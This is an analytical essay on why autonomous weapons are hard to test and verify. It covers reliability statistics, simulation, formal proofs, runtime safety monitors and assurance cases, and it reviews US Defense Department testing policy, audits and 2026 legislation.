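Engineers knew about the limits of testing long before drones could choose their own targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of at least ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

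Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two shortcuts. One was to correct errors as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common errors appear early, leaving testers with rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system, where the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

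The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Adding a second recognition model to a drone could have the same weakness. If each model misidentifies 1 per cent of vehicles and the errors are independent, both will be wrong about one vehicle in 10,000. If both misidentify the same muddy trucks, the rate could be close to one in 100.

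The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To have a good chance of showing that it was 20 per cent safer, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars roughly 500 years.

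Companies now have much larger fleets, so they could drive the same number of miles in less time. Kalra and Paddock also found that testing was feasible for more common events. If the same 100 cars drove 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take two months, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate of reported injuries was no higher than that of human drivers.

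Whether testing can show that a weapon is safe enough depends on the failure rate required. Tests can establish a rate of one in 100, but not one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because militaries also need protection from the enemy, which depends on complex technology. If a government would accept one wrong strike in 1,000, a few thousand representative tests could support the claim that a weapon meets that limit, but making the tests representative is the harder problem for an autonomous weapon.

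### Replies to the pessimistic conclusion

Airliners are very safe, and aviation authorities approve them without a million years of test flights, but this approval doesn't rest on measured software failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that the usual requirement for airliners, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, excludes software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the software standard's explanation that available methods of predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead have to follow a demanding process of reviews and tests against requirements.

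The airliner record does show that a good process can produce very safe machines. It is harder to know in advance that it has done so in a new case. If a process has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes this figure is 92 per cent, far below what an airliner needs. Engineers gain further confidence by keeping designs simple and changing little from one model to the next. A drone with a learned recognition model benefits less from this practice, because retraining can change all the model's parameters at once. Unlike an airliner, the drone also faces an enemy trying to make its software fail on every flight.

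A better reply is that testers never start from complete ignorance. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to include what they already know. Suppose engineers believe with probability $\theta$ that a drone already meets a strict goal, a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and want to show only that the rate is no higher than a looser limit $p$. The calculation uses the least favourable assumptions compatible with that belief. For a clean record, these are that the drone only just meets the goal if the engineers are right, and only just exceeds the limit if they are wrong. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the drone is within the limit is then at least

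$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

If engineers aim for a failure rate of one in 10,000 and will accept no more than one in 1,000, they need 2,995 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the weapon is within the limit. That number assumes no prior belief about the weapon. If they are already 90 per cent sure that it meets the goal, they need only about 830 tests, but if they are only 10 per cent sure, they need about 5,700. For self-driving cars, the same method reduces Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles to 69 million with a strong prior belief and raises it to 476 million with a weak one.

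Prior knowledge can therefore make testing feasible, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior belief. Engineers who start out 90 per cent sure that a drone is ten times better than necessary need good grounds for that belief, such as a long record of very similar drones or a simple, separately checked safety mechanism. A failure also adds more to the required testing than it does in the classical calculation, because it is strong evidence against a belief that the system almost never fails. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples with a single death, their method required 3.9 billion miles, while the classical calculation required 243 million. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had worked on this approach still wrote that strong claims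 "remain hard to prove".

Evidence about components can supply some of the prior knowledge. A factory can test a fuze or a motor thousands of times, and the Institute for Defense Analyses describes methods that combine data from several phases of testing when operational tests are few. This approach works well for parts that wear out but less well for faults in how the parts fit together, because a model of the whole system usually assumes that the parts interact as the designer planned. Testing a boat's engine, controller and navigation software separately would not have revealed what happened when someone switched on the autonomy while the boat was under tow.

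Narrowing the conditions in which an autonomous weapon may operate is the most useful response to limited testing, because it leaves fewer combinations to test. Suppose an army approves its drone for two kinds of weather, one type of terrain, two types of target and two levels of clutter, but keeps all four levels of jamming, which the enemy controls. This reduces the 1,024 combinations to 32. Testers still need 2,995 tests without a failure to demonstrate a given overall failure rate, but they can now run more than 90 on each combination, so the result is much more likely to apply in the field.

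A narrow envelope can also make targets less rare. If one object in ten is a target, as might be true in waters that civilian ships have left, 91 per cent of the recognition software's flags in the earlier example would be correct, instead of 9 per cent. One flag in 11 would still be wrong, and that could lead to an attack on a hospital ship.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reach a similar conclusion about a different technology, AI agents that help commanders plan and manage operations. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the practices could not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. If testing methods improve, they say, tests could support narrower claims, such as that a system performs acceptably within a bounded mission. They also recommend giving test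 evidence an expiry date, since the system and its surroundings change.

Narrow approval makes a weapon less useful, and commanders will want to use it outside the approved conditions. An enemy can also change the conditions after launch by lighting smoke pots or driving civilian traffic onto the road, so that the test record no longer applies to that flight.

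## What verification and testing methods can establish

Testers cannot fly a drone through every situation it may meet, so they combine live flights with other kinds of evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes 29 methods for government test teams. The department warns that no single method can produce enough evidence, and it does not claim that using all 29 would guarantee success.

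The main trade-off is between coverage and realism. Testers can examine huge numbers of situations only by simplifying them, while the most realistic tests cost too much to run more than a few times. The department therefore recommends alternating between simplified and realistic tests. Testers start with one part of the weapon, such as the recognition model and its camera, and run many cheap, simplified tests on it. They use the results to pick the most informative conditions for a few realistic tests, then add more parts and repeat the cycle until they are testing the whole weapon.

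### Simulation

Engineers test a weapon in simulation by connecting its software to a program that calculates what the sensors would detect and how the weapon would move. They can also combine real and simulated elements, for instance by flying a drone over an empty range while a computer feeds it signals from simulated missile launchers. Or they can put the software on a stand-in aircraft, as DARPA did with the X-62A.

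According to the Department of Defense, simulation can test a weapon's software in trillions of scenarios. If each scenario were a half-hour mission, a single processor would need 57 million years to run a trillion of them at normal speed. Running the simulations 1,000 times faster on 100,000 processors would cut this to about seven months. Tests on that scale therefore need short scenarios or a very simplified world. The department adds that some decision software behaves realistically only at normal speed, which removes much of the advantage of simulation.

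Passing these tests shows that a weapon works in simulation, but it may still fail in real use if the simulator leaves out conditions that cause failures. In the AegisBench experiment, for example, training on darkened images helped much less with real night photographs than with simulated dusk. An enemy's behaviour is even harder to simulate, because hostile countries hide their tactics and deliberately mislead observers.

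Engineers validate a simulator by running some of the same tests live and comparing the results. The department advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose simulated and real drones both hit the aim point on average, but the sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 metre in the simulator and 3 metres in reality. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the simulator predicts that one drone in 1.7 million will land more than 5 metres to the left or right, when the real figure is about one in ten.

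Rare failures are harder to compare. If the simulator predicts a failure rate of 1 per cent and the true rate is 5 per cent, there is a 21 per cent chance that 30 live flights will include no failures and give testers no reason to doubt the simulator.

The department also advises testers to drop conditions in which they already know the software will fail or easily succeed. This avoids expensive flights, but it relies on the simulator to identify the easy conditions. If the simulator wrongly makes dusk look easy, testers will skip the flights that would have exposed the mistake. A few live flights in randomly chosen conditions, including supposedly easy ones, would reduce this risk.

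CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the department give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own. More people would examine a shared tool, so they would probably find more of its errors. But any error they missed, say in how smoke looks to an infrared camera, would affect the tests of every weapon evaluated with that tool.

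### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests can easily miss rare failures. An automated search uses the results so far to choose the next test. It may look for results far outside the normal range, or for a boundary where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour.

Suppose a simulated drone avoids a power line when visibility is 1,000 metres but hits it at 200. A search program tries 600 metres, then keeps halving the interval that contains the change. Ten simulations locate the change to within a metre, whereas checking every metre would take about 800. Engineers then know roughly where the operating envelope should end, and testers know where to concentrate their live flights.

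This search is reliable only if the simulator is accurate and the drone's behaviour changes only once in the interval. The drone might also fail between 700 and 710 metres, for example, because its software switches camera settings there. If the drone passes at 600 metres, the program then tests only lower visibilities and misses this second failure. A search over ten conditions at once is also much harder, because the boundary is then a complicated surface instead of a single point.

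In adversarial testing, people or AI programs play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail, for example with decoys, jamming or false data. If they succeed, they have proved that the version they tested has a weakness. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that has learned to stop at a certain shade of red instead of at stop signs. A test with ordinary stop signs would not reveal this, but someone trying to halt the vehicle might think of hanging up a red sheet.

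Failing to find a weakness is weaker evidence than finding one, because a real enemy may have more time or a better idea. Two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15, with five in common. The first team found five of the second team's 15, or a third, which suggests that it found about a third of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because a weakness that is easy for one team to find is usually easy for the other.

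Testers can't turn the results of these searches directly into a failure rate, because they chose the conditions for being dangerous.

Engineers can also look for failures without running the weapon. In system-theoretic process analysis, they diagram the people and software that control the system and the commands they exchange. For each command, they ask what harm could follow if a controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Before the drone boat accident of June 2025, this would have meant asking what would happen if someone enabled the boat's autonomy while it was under tow.

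The department describes a team that used this analysis before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues after the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews were complete, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for handing control from the software back to a human might be unsafe. This is good evidence that the compulsory reviews had missed important problems, though nobody knows how many of the 50 would have caused an accident. The method does not produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on the skill of its users.

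### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of cases. Engineers write a precise model of the system and a property it must have, such as "the warhead never arms outside the boundary". In model checking, a program then examines every state the model can reach.

If a model of a drone has five modes and three yes-or-no conditions (radio link working, warhead armed, drone inside the boundary), it has $5\times2^3=40$ states, and a program can check all of them instantly. Another 20 yes-or-no conditions would raise the number to about 42 million, and 20 more would raise it to about 44 trillion. For systems too large to check state by state, engineers can sometimes write a logical argument that covers all the states at once and have a program check each step.

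The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in their input can change their output. The department recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which can prove that a mathematical model of a system has a specified property. A proof covers every case within its scope, including rare ones that a series of tests could miss. But it applies to the real weapon only if the model matches the weapon, and it is useful only if the property expresses what people want.

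In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense claims that formal verification ensures that requirements are complete, consistent and unambiguous. It can help with consistency and ambiguity, but it can't ensure that a requirement includes everything that matters to its purpose. In one of the guidebook's examples, engineers require a robot arm to grasp a tool and never to touch an object. A formal check could find the contradiction, since the tool is an object. If the engineers then required the arm to avoid only the objects on a list, the contradiction would disappear. They may be able to prove that the arm meets this requirement, but it could still knock over an object they forgot to list.

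### A monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary

Engineers cannot prove that a large recognition model identifies trucks correctly without a precise definition of a truck in terms of pixels. They can instead use runtime assurance, in which a small, separately checked monitor overrides the complex software when the weapon is about to cross a safety limit. The Department of Defense says that a validated monitor relaxes the evidence requirements for certifying the rest of the system. If engineers keep the monitor's code separate, they can also retrain the recognition model without redoing the monitor's proof.

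Take a drone that can hover, and a monitor that must keep it inside the box its operator drew. The proof assumes that the drone's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. It also assumes that the drone flies no faster than $v$ and can slow down at a rate of at least $b$. The monitor checks the position every $T$ seconds, and the brakes take up to $\tau$ seconds to respond. It orders the drone to stop when the estimated distance to the edge is no greater than the margin

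$$m=\varepsilon+v(T+\tau)+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The margin allows for the position error, the distance the drone covers before it brakes, and the braking distance. For illustration, let the position error be at most 10 metres, the speed 20 metres per second, and the braking rate 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks every 0.4 seconds and the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds, the margin is

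$$m=10+20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=10+10+40=60\text{ metres}.$$

The proof starts at the last check before the monitor ordered a stop. The estimated distance to the edge was then more than 60 metres, so the true distance was more than 50. The drone covered at most 10 metres before the brakes responded, which left more than 40. Braking took at most 40 metres, so the drone stopped inside the box regardless of what the rest of its software did.

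The proof covers every flight that starts outside the margin and meets the assumptions, which no number of test flights could do. But it doesn't establish that the position error stays below 10 metres, or that the brakes work in a strong wind. Engineers have to measure these things, so the $3/n$ bound on what clean tests can show still applies, though to a much simpler question than whether the whole drone behaves well.

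Conditions can also change after engineers make those measurements. The department gives the example of an aircraft designed to navigate by GPS in a minor conflict but later needed in a war where GPS is unavailable. Suppose jamming cuts off our drone's satellite signal. The drone then estimates its position from its motion sensors, and the possible error grows by half a metre every second. After 200 seconds the error could be 110 metres instead of 10. If the monitor still uses a margin of 60 metres, the drone could stop 100 metres outside the box. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because the position error now exceeds the limit assumed in the proof.

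A better monitor would widen the margin as the error grows. After $t$ seconds of jamming, the margin would be $60+0.5t$ metres. If the box is 300 metres wide, the margins on opposite sides meet after three minutes, and the drone has nowhere left to fly within its limits. It could land, but the enemy might then capture it. The enemy could also use jamming to stop every drone with this monitor.

False satellite signals would be worse than jamming because they can make the receiver report a precise but wrong position, so the monitor would not widen its margin. Engineers could add an independent check, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored images, but they would have to show that the camera works at night and over snow.

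Even if the monitor works perfectly, the drone can still hit the milk tanker in the middle of the box. The proof covers position, speed and time, but not what a truck carries or whether attacking it is lawful. Engineers could add a rule that the drone may attack only if its model gives "tanker" a score above 0.9, and prove that the drone follows it. That proof would cover only the score, so the drone could still attack any milk tanker that scored above 0.9.

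The department suggests that monitors can prevent decisions that break the rules of engagement. Monitors can enforce rules that software can check from reliable measurements, such as a time limit or a no-strike area. The department acknowledges that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define.

### Why "combatant" and "excessive" resist specification

"Stay inside the box" is easy to turn into coordinates, but "attack only combatants" is much harder to specify because, under the law of war, a person's status can depend on facts that a sensor does not record. Soldiers are generally lawful targets unless they have surrendered or wounds have put them out of action, and civilians are generally protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle on a hillside may be a soldier or a shepherd guarding his animals.

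Suppose a drone decides whether someone is a combatant using only what its sensors record. If a soldier and a shepherd produce identical sensor data, the drone must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Better sensors help only if they can detect a difference. Engineers could write the requirement in terms of a person's actual status, but a proof that the drone meets it would have to assume that the sensor data reveals that status, which is the point in doubt.

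"Excessive" raises a different difficulty. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An engineer might write this as

$$H\le kA,$$

where $H$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the military advantage and $k$ is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Proving that a program applies this formula would be easy. But there is no agreed unit for $A$ and no agreed value for $k$. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan. Destroying the fuel truck is worth a great deal before the enemy's tanks refuel and much less an hour later, though the truck may look the same.

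Engineers have to replace legal terms with things they can measure, such as a vehicle's shape or the number of people detected within 50 metres. A drone that follows these substitutes exactly passes verification. It still fails validation if the substitutes allow an attack that a commander who knew all the facts would have forbidden, for example because people were sheltering out of sight in a cellar.

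Human soldiers also lack exact definitions of these terms and misjudge them. A substitute for an exact definition can be good enough if most of its mistakes lead to no attack. A rule to attack only a known class of warship, in waters that civilian ships have left, would miss many lawful targets but should rarely select an unlawful one. Engineers would struggle to find an equally safe rule for attacking people in a town.

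The Department of Defense acknowledges that requirements do not spell out ethical behaviour in ways testers can check, and that its five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) have no established standards for testing. CNAS wants officials and engineers to turn such principles into measurable quantities. This should work fairly well for "governable", since testers can time how long an operator takes to shut a weapon down. It will help less where people disagree about what a principle requires.

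### From evidence to approval

An official deciding whether to approve a weapon may have simulations, proofs and flight results that each relate to a different question. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument. Engineers start with a main claim, such as "the drone will not attack outside its box", and divide it into smaller claims about position error, the monitor and the brakes. They attach evidence to each claim and explain why the evidence supports it. They also record possible objections, called defeaters, and how they have answered them.

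An assurance case makes missing evidence easier to notice but adds no evidence itself. Small doubts can also add up. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and engineers are 95 per cent sure of each, independent doubts leave them only 60 per cent sure of all ten. Depending on how the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess.

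Richard and colleagues argue that the weakest part of an assurance case for AI agents in military command is the link between the test results and the claim about behaviour in the field. They list eight assumptions behind established testing methods and argue that the properties of agents weaken all eight. A military could therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to expect an agent to behave the same way in the field.

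Testers often sort similar cases into groups and try one from each. In one scenario, an agent proposes two changes to a commander's forces. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main force, an hour before the operation. If testers put both in a group called "unit reassignments", they might test only the harmless one.

In another scenario, an agent keeps a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences along with the observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. These memories can change the agent's behaviour without any change to its software, so nothing prompts a new test. To deal with such problems, Richard and colleagues suggest judging the whole series of steps an agent takes as well as the final result, and measuring how much its behaviour varies between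 runs.

The scenarios are hypothetical, and most of the weaknesses are inferred from how agents and testing methods work rather than from experiments. The analysis also relies mainly on public American, British and NATO documents, so classified programmes may already do better. The point about grouping applies to drones too, since testers might put fuel tankers and milk tankers in one group. The point about memory matters much less for a drone that has fixed parameters and starts every flight afresh.

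Officials can approve a weapon one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications during training. Testers divide a mission into tasks, set measures such as accuracy and time, and run realistic scenarios for each task. Officials might then approve a drone to search for tankers on open roads by day, but not in towns or at night. Such an approval is narrow enough for a feasible number of tests to support it.

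The comparison with human training has limits. An examiner can infer a lot from a short driving test because people bring general abilities that the test does not measure. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless vehicle designed for marked American roads that commanders might need in the United Kingdom. A human driver could adapt after a reminder to keep left, but the vehicle's software might have no way to use one. Approved tasks can also conflict. A drone may be good at keeping a truck in view and at staying away from houses, yet behave unpredictably when the truck drives into a village. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and any pair might conflict in this way.

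Users may also employ a weapon outside the limits of its approval, sometimes for good reasons. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later developed techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. Those crews could use their own judgement as they adapted, but if commanders give an autonomous weapon a new task, its software has to handle conditions in which nobody has tested it.

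### Testing after fielding

Because tests before deployment can't cover everything, the Department of Defense recommends continuing to test weapons in service. Armed forces would collect data and user reports, run regular exercises, and employ teams to look for new weaknesses. They would learn how each weapon performs in the conditions it actually meets, including ones no tester had thought of.

A failure rate measured in use is accurate only if investigators find the failures. Suppose 10,000 drones fly and ten hit the wrong object, but investigators discover only one of the ten. The failure rate will look like one in 10,000 when it is one in 1,000. The department recommends logging what the software detected and how it reached its decisions, which can help engineers tell a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. But a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its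 log, and jamming can stop it from transmitting the log beforehand.

A failure that first appears in combat may kill someone before engineers can correct it. The engineers may still be able to prevent the same failure in the rest of the fleet if commanders are willing to ground the weapon while the cause is found.

### What the Pentagon lists as unsolved

According to the Department of Defense, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". This is partly because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation and are used to human operators, who fill in what an order leaves out. The department recommends involving testers from the start and having operators check storyboards of each task. An operator who went through the fuel truck mission step by step might well ask what the drone would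 do about a milk tanker, but nobody can be sure that such a review has raised every important question.

Predicting how opaque components will perform in untested situations is another open problem. Monitors can limit the harm a learned model causes, and searches can find some of its failures, but neither lets engineers fully predict what the model will do.

The department also judges that methods for testing how well people and autonomous systems work together are immature. In the accidents where operators misjudged a weapon, a test of the machine alone would not have reproduced their mistakes. Simulation tools for realistic tests are undeveloped or at an early stage, and test ranges lack much of the software they need.

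The department also describes, but does not resolve, a dilemma in which commanders urgently want an autonomous system for a combat operation. The system might save lives, but testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. Better testing would reduce the uncertainty, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

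The department's guidebook has a chart that shows testers which methods help with each of 15 challenges. It marks assurance cases as helping with 13 challenges and formal verification with only four. These counts show how widely a method applies, not how much it can prove, and an assurance case produces no evidence of its own. The table below compares what the main methods can do about each source of the gap between intended and actual behaviour.

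| Method | Requirement misses the purpose | System misses the requirement | Field conditions unlike those tested | Operators misjudge the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Helps if people judge the results against the purpose | Finds many failures if the simulator is accurate | Covers only the conditions that engineers model | Helps if real operators take part |
| Automated search | Little help | Finds rare failures efficiently, but can miss isolated ones | Locates where performance drops, if the simulator is accurate | Can show operators where the limits are |
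| Adversarial testing | May expose loopholes | Proves that a weakness exists, never that none remains | Prepares for enemy tricks that testers think of | Helps if testers also try to deceive operators |
| Hazard analysis | Can reveal missing requirements | Finds design flaws, but gives no failure rate | Covers only hazards that analysts imagine | Good at finding confusing commands and handovers |
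| Formal verification | Finds contradictions, but not everything missing | Strongest evidence, if the model matches the machine | No guarantee once an assumption fails | Little help |
| Runtime assurance | Little help beyond the limits it enforces | Prevents breaches of measurable limits | Helps while its own sensors and assumptions hold | Can block some mistaken commands |
| Assurance case | Opens the link to the purpose to challenge | Organises evidence but adds none | Records assumptions that people can recheck | Can tell operators what the evidence covers |
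| Approval task by task | Connects tests to real missions | Good evidence for the approved task | Limits use to tested conditions, if users comply | Makes clear what the weapon may do |
| Testing after fielding | Helps if someone checks what each strike achieved | Can find failures too rare for earlier tests | Samples real conditions, but may find failures only after harm | Shows how operators really use the weapon |

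## Whether the required testing is done

These methods can narrow the gap only if armed forces use them, preferably before using the weapon in combat. Most of the public evidence on whether they do is American, because the United States publishes its rules, audits of its testing and some of the results.

### What the American directive demands

The 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to go through "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" test and evaluation. The tests should give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon should also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should break off or ask the operator. Testers have to look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram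 the software with new data.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of tests, only a principle that the standard should match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. One programme could therefore claim to comply after 30 tests without a failure, and another only after 2,995. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a gun that fires at missiles over open sea doesn't need the same evidence as a drone over a town, but the flexibility makes compliance very hard to audit.

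Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval twice, each time from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that there is a plan for testing the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls, and that someone will watch for changes in data, surroundings or use that could cause failures.

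A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. The directive does not define "substantially". Retraining a recognition model can change every parameter without changing the model's task, so a programme manager could honestly call the result a new algorithm or a routine update.

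The exemptions cover many familiar weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects rather than people as targets. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the Patriot's record in 2003. The directive does not apply at all to mines or unarmed craft, presumably including the drone boat that capsized a towboat off California.

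The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate chapter on testing, so a waived weapon still formally needs realistic tests. But the officials who would have confirmed that those tests took place are no longer involved. The senior review is also the only part of the directive that clearly makes fielding depend on test results. For weapons exempt from the review, other acquisition rules determine how much testing must happen before fielding.

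### How often officials have applied it

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. In March 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The department has since been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the review and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

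Perhaps there was nothing to review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but describes them as not yet in widespread development. Or programmes may have classified their weapons to fit an exemption. Under the 2023 directive, officials are to document each such decision before development and again before fielding. Outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right if the department published the number of exemptions each year, even without naming the weapons.

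### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for rigorous testing of AI systems. Its demanding definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum also seeks to stop suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help testers, who otherwise might not know that the software in the field differs from the version they tested.

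A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six sets of questions about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) worried that the revision might shorten testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American access to its bases. If he is right, an enemy might work hard to find a fault that random tests would almost never reveal.

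The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no revised text appears to have become public since. The 2023 version therefore remains the best available guide to the rules.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent more than two years examining how the Pentagon tests weapons in general. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares the Pentagon's policies with four practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, get regular feedback from users and work with "digital twins", detailed computer models that engineers update to match the real product.

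GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and for urgent purchases. The practices were largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most spending on weapons, and from key documents of the eight weapon programmes GAO examined. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

The audit compared written policies with a standard designed to deliver products quickly. It did not count tests or single out autonomous weapons, and a programme could follow all four practices without ever testing its drone in smoke. Still, the late involvement of testers matters for an autonomous weapon, because by then it may be too late to correct a requirement that does not serve its purpose.

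The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, gives results for individual weapons in its annual report, published in March 2026. The AARGM-ER missile succeeded in only one of three test shots in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Navy plans to field it before the most realistic tests. But this is only one example, and the missile's problems may have nothing to do with target selection.

DOT&E has become much smaller. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian staff. The order cut the office from about 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A second Hegseth memorandum, in November 2025, called for less oversight of testing and simpler requirements.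 GAO had finished its draft by then, so it did not assess what the changes would do.

The Army, Navy and Air Force run the tests themselves, so a smaller DOT&E does not necessarily mean fewer tests. DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results independently. It also decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs under the directive. If the armed forces had 20 kinds of drone and updated the software on each every month, there would be up to 240 such decisions a year. An office of 46 people, with many other weapons to oversee, would probably have to approve most of the changes with little review or leave the decisions to the programmes.

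### The case for fielding sooner

The administration argues that soldiers are safer with a good weapon now than with a thoroughly tested one much later. GAO's figures support the complaint about delay. In 2025 the Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. A drone that spent 12 years in development would meet jammers and decoys that did not exist when engineers wrote its requirements. Slow testing can therefore increase distribution shift, which is an argument for fielding the drone sooner and continuing the tests in service.

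A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a new anti-drone gun would save $s$ soldiers a month but has a fault that kills $h$ friendly soldiers a month. Testing would delay it by $D$ months and remove the fault. The number of months the gun must then serve before the delay has saved more lives than it cost is

$$T=\frac{D(s-h)}{h}.$$

If the gun saves four soldiers a month and kills one every two months, a six-month delay makes up for the lives it lost only after 42 months of service. If the fault kills two a month, it does so after six. So the decision depends heavily on $h$, the number of soldiers the fault kills each month, which the tests were supposed to measure. A commander who skips the tests has to guess $h$, and a rare fault shared by every gun could look like $h=0$ for a long time.

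Engineers may also find and correct the fault in service, which would make early fielding better than the formula suggests. But someone has to investigate each failure, and the Pentagon has been cutting the office that sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Early fielding may also save less time than officials hope. GAO argues that test results are often blamed for delays that began with unrealistic plans.

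### Two bills in the Senate

On 8 June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced one bill on autonomous weapons, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced another. Both would write much of the directive into law, so a defense secretary could not remove the testing requirements by revising a policy.

Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, repeats long passages of the directive but makes several stricter. Tests would have to include a realistic civilian presence that moves and reacts. The Pentagon would have to test weapons' resistance to cyberattack every quarter and issue guidance on adversarial testing. DOT&E would keep a central record of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour. Defensive weapons that cover densely populated areas would lose their exemption from senior review. The bill's section on that review also has no waiver for urgent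 need.

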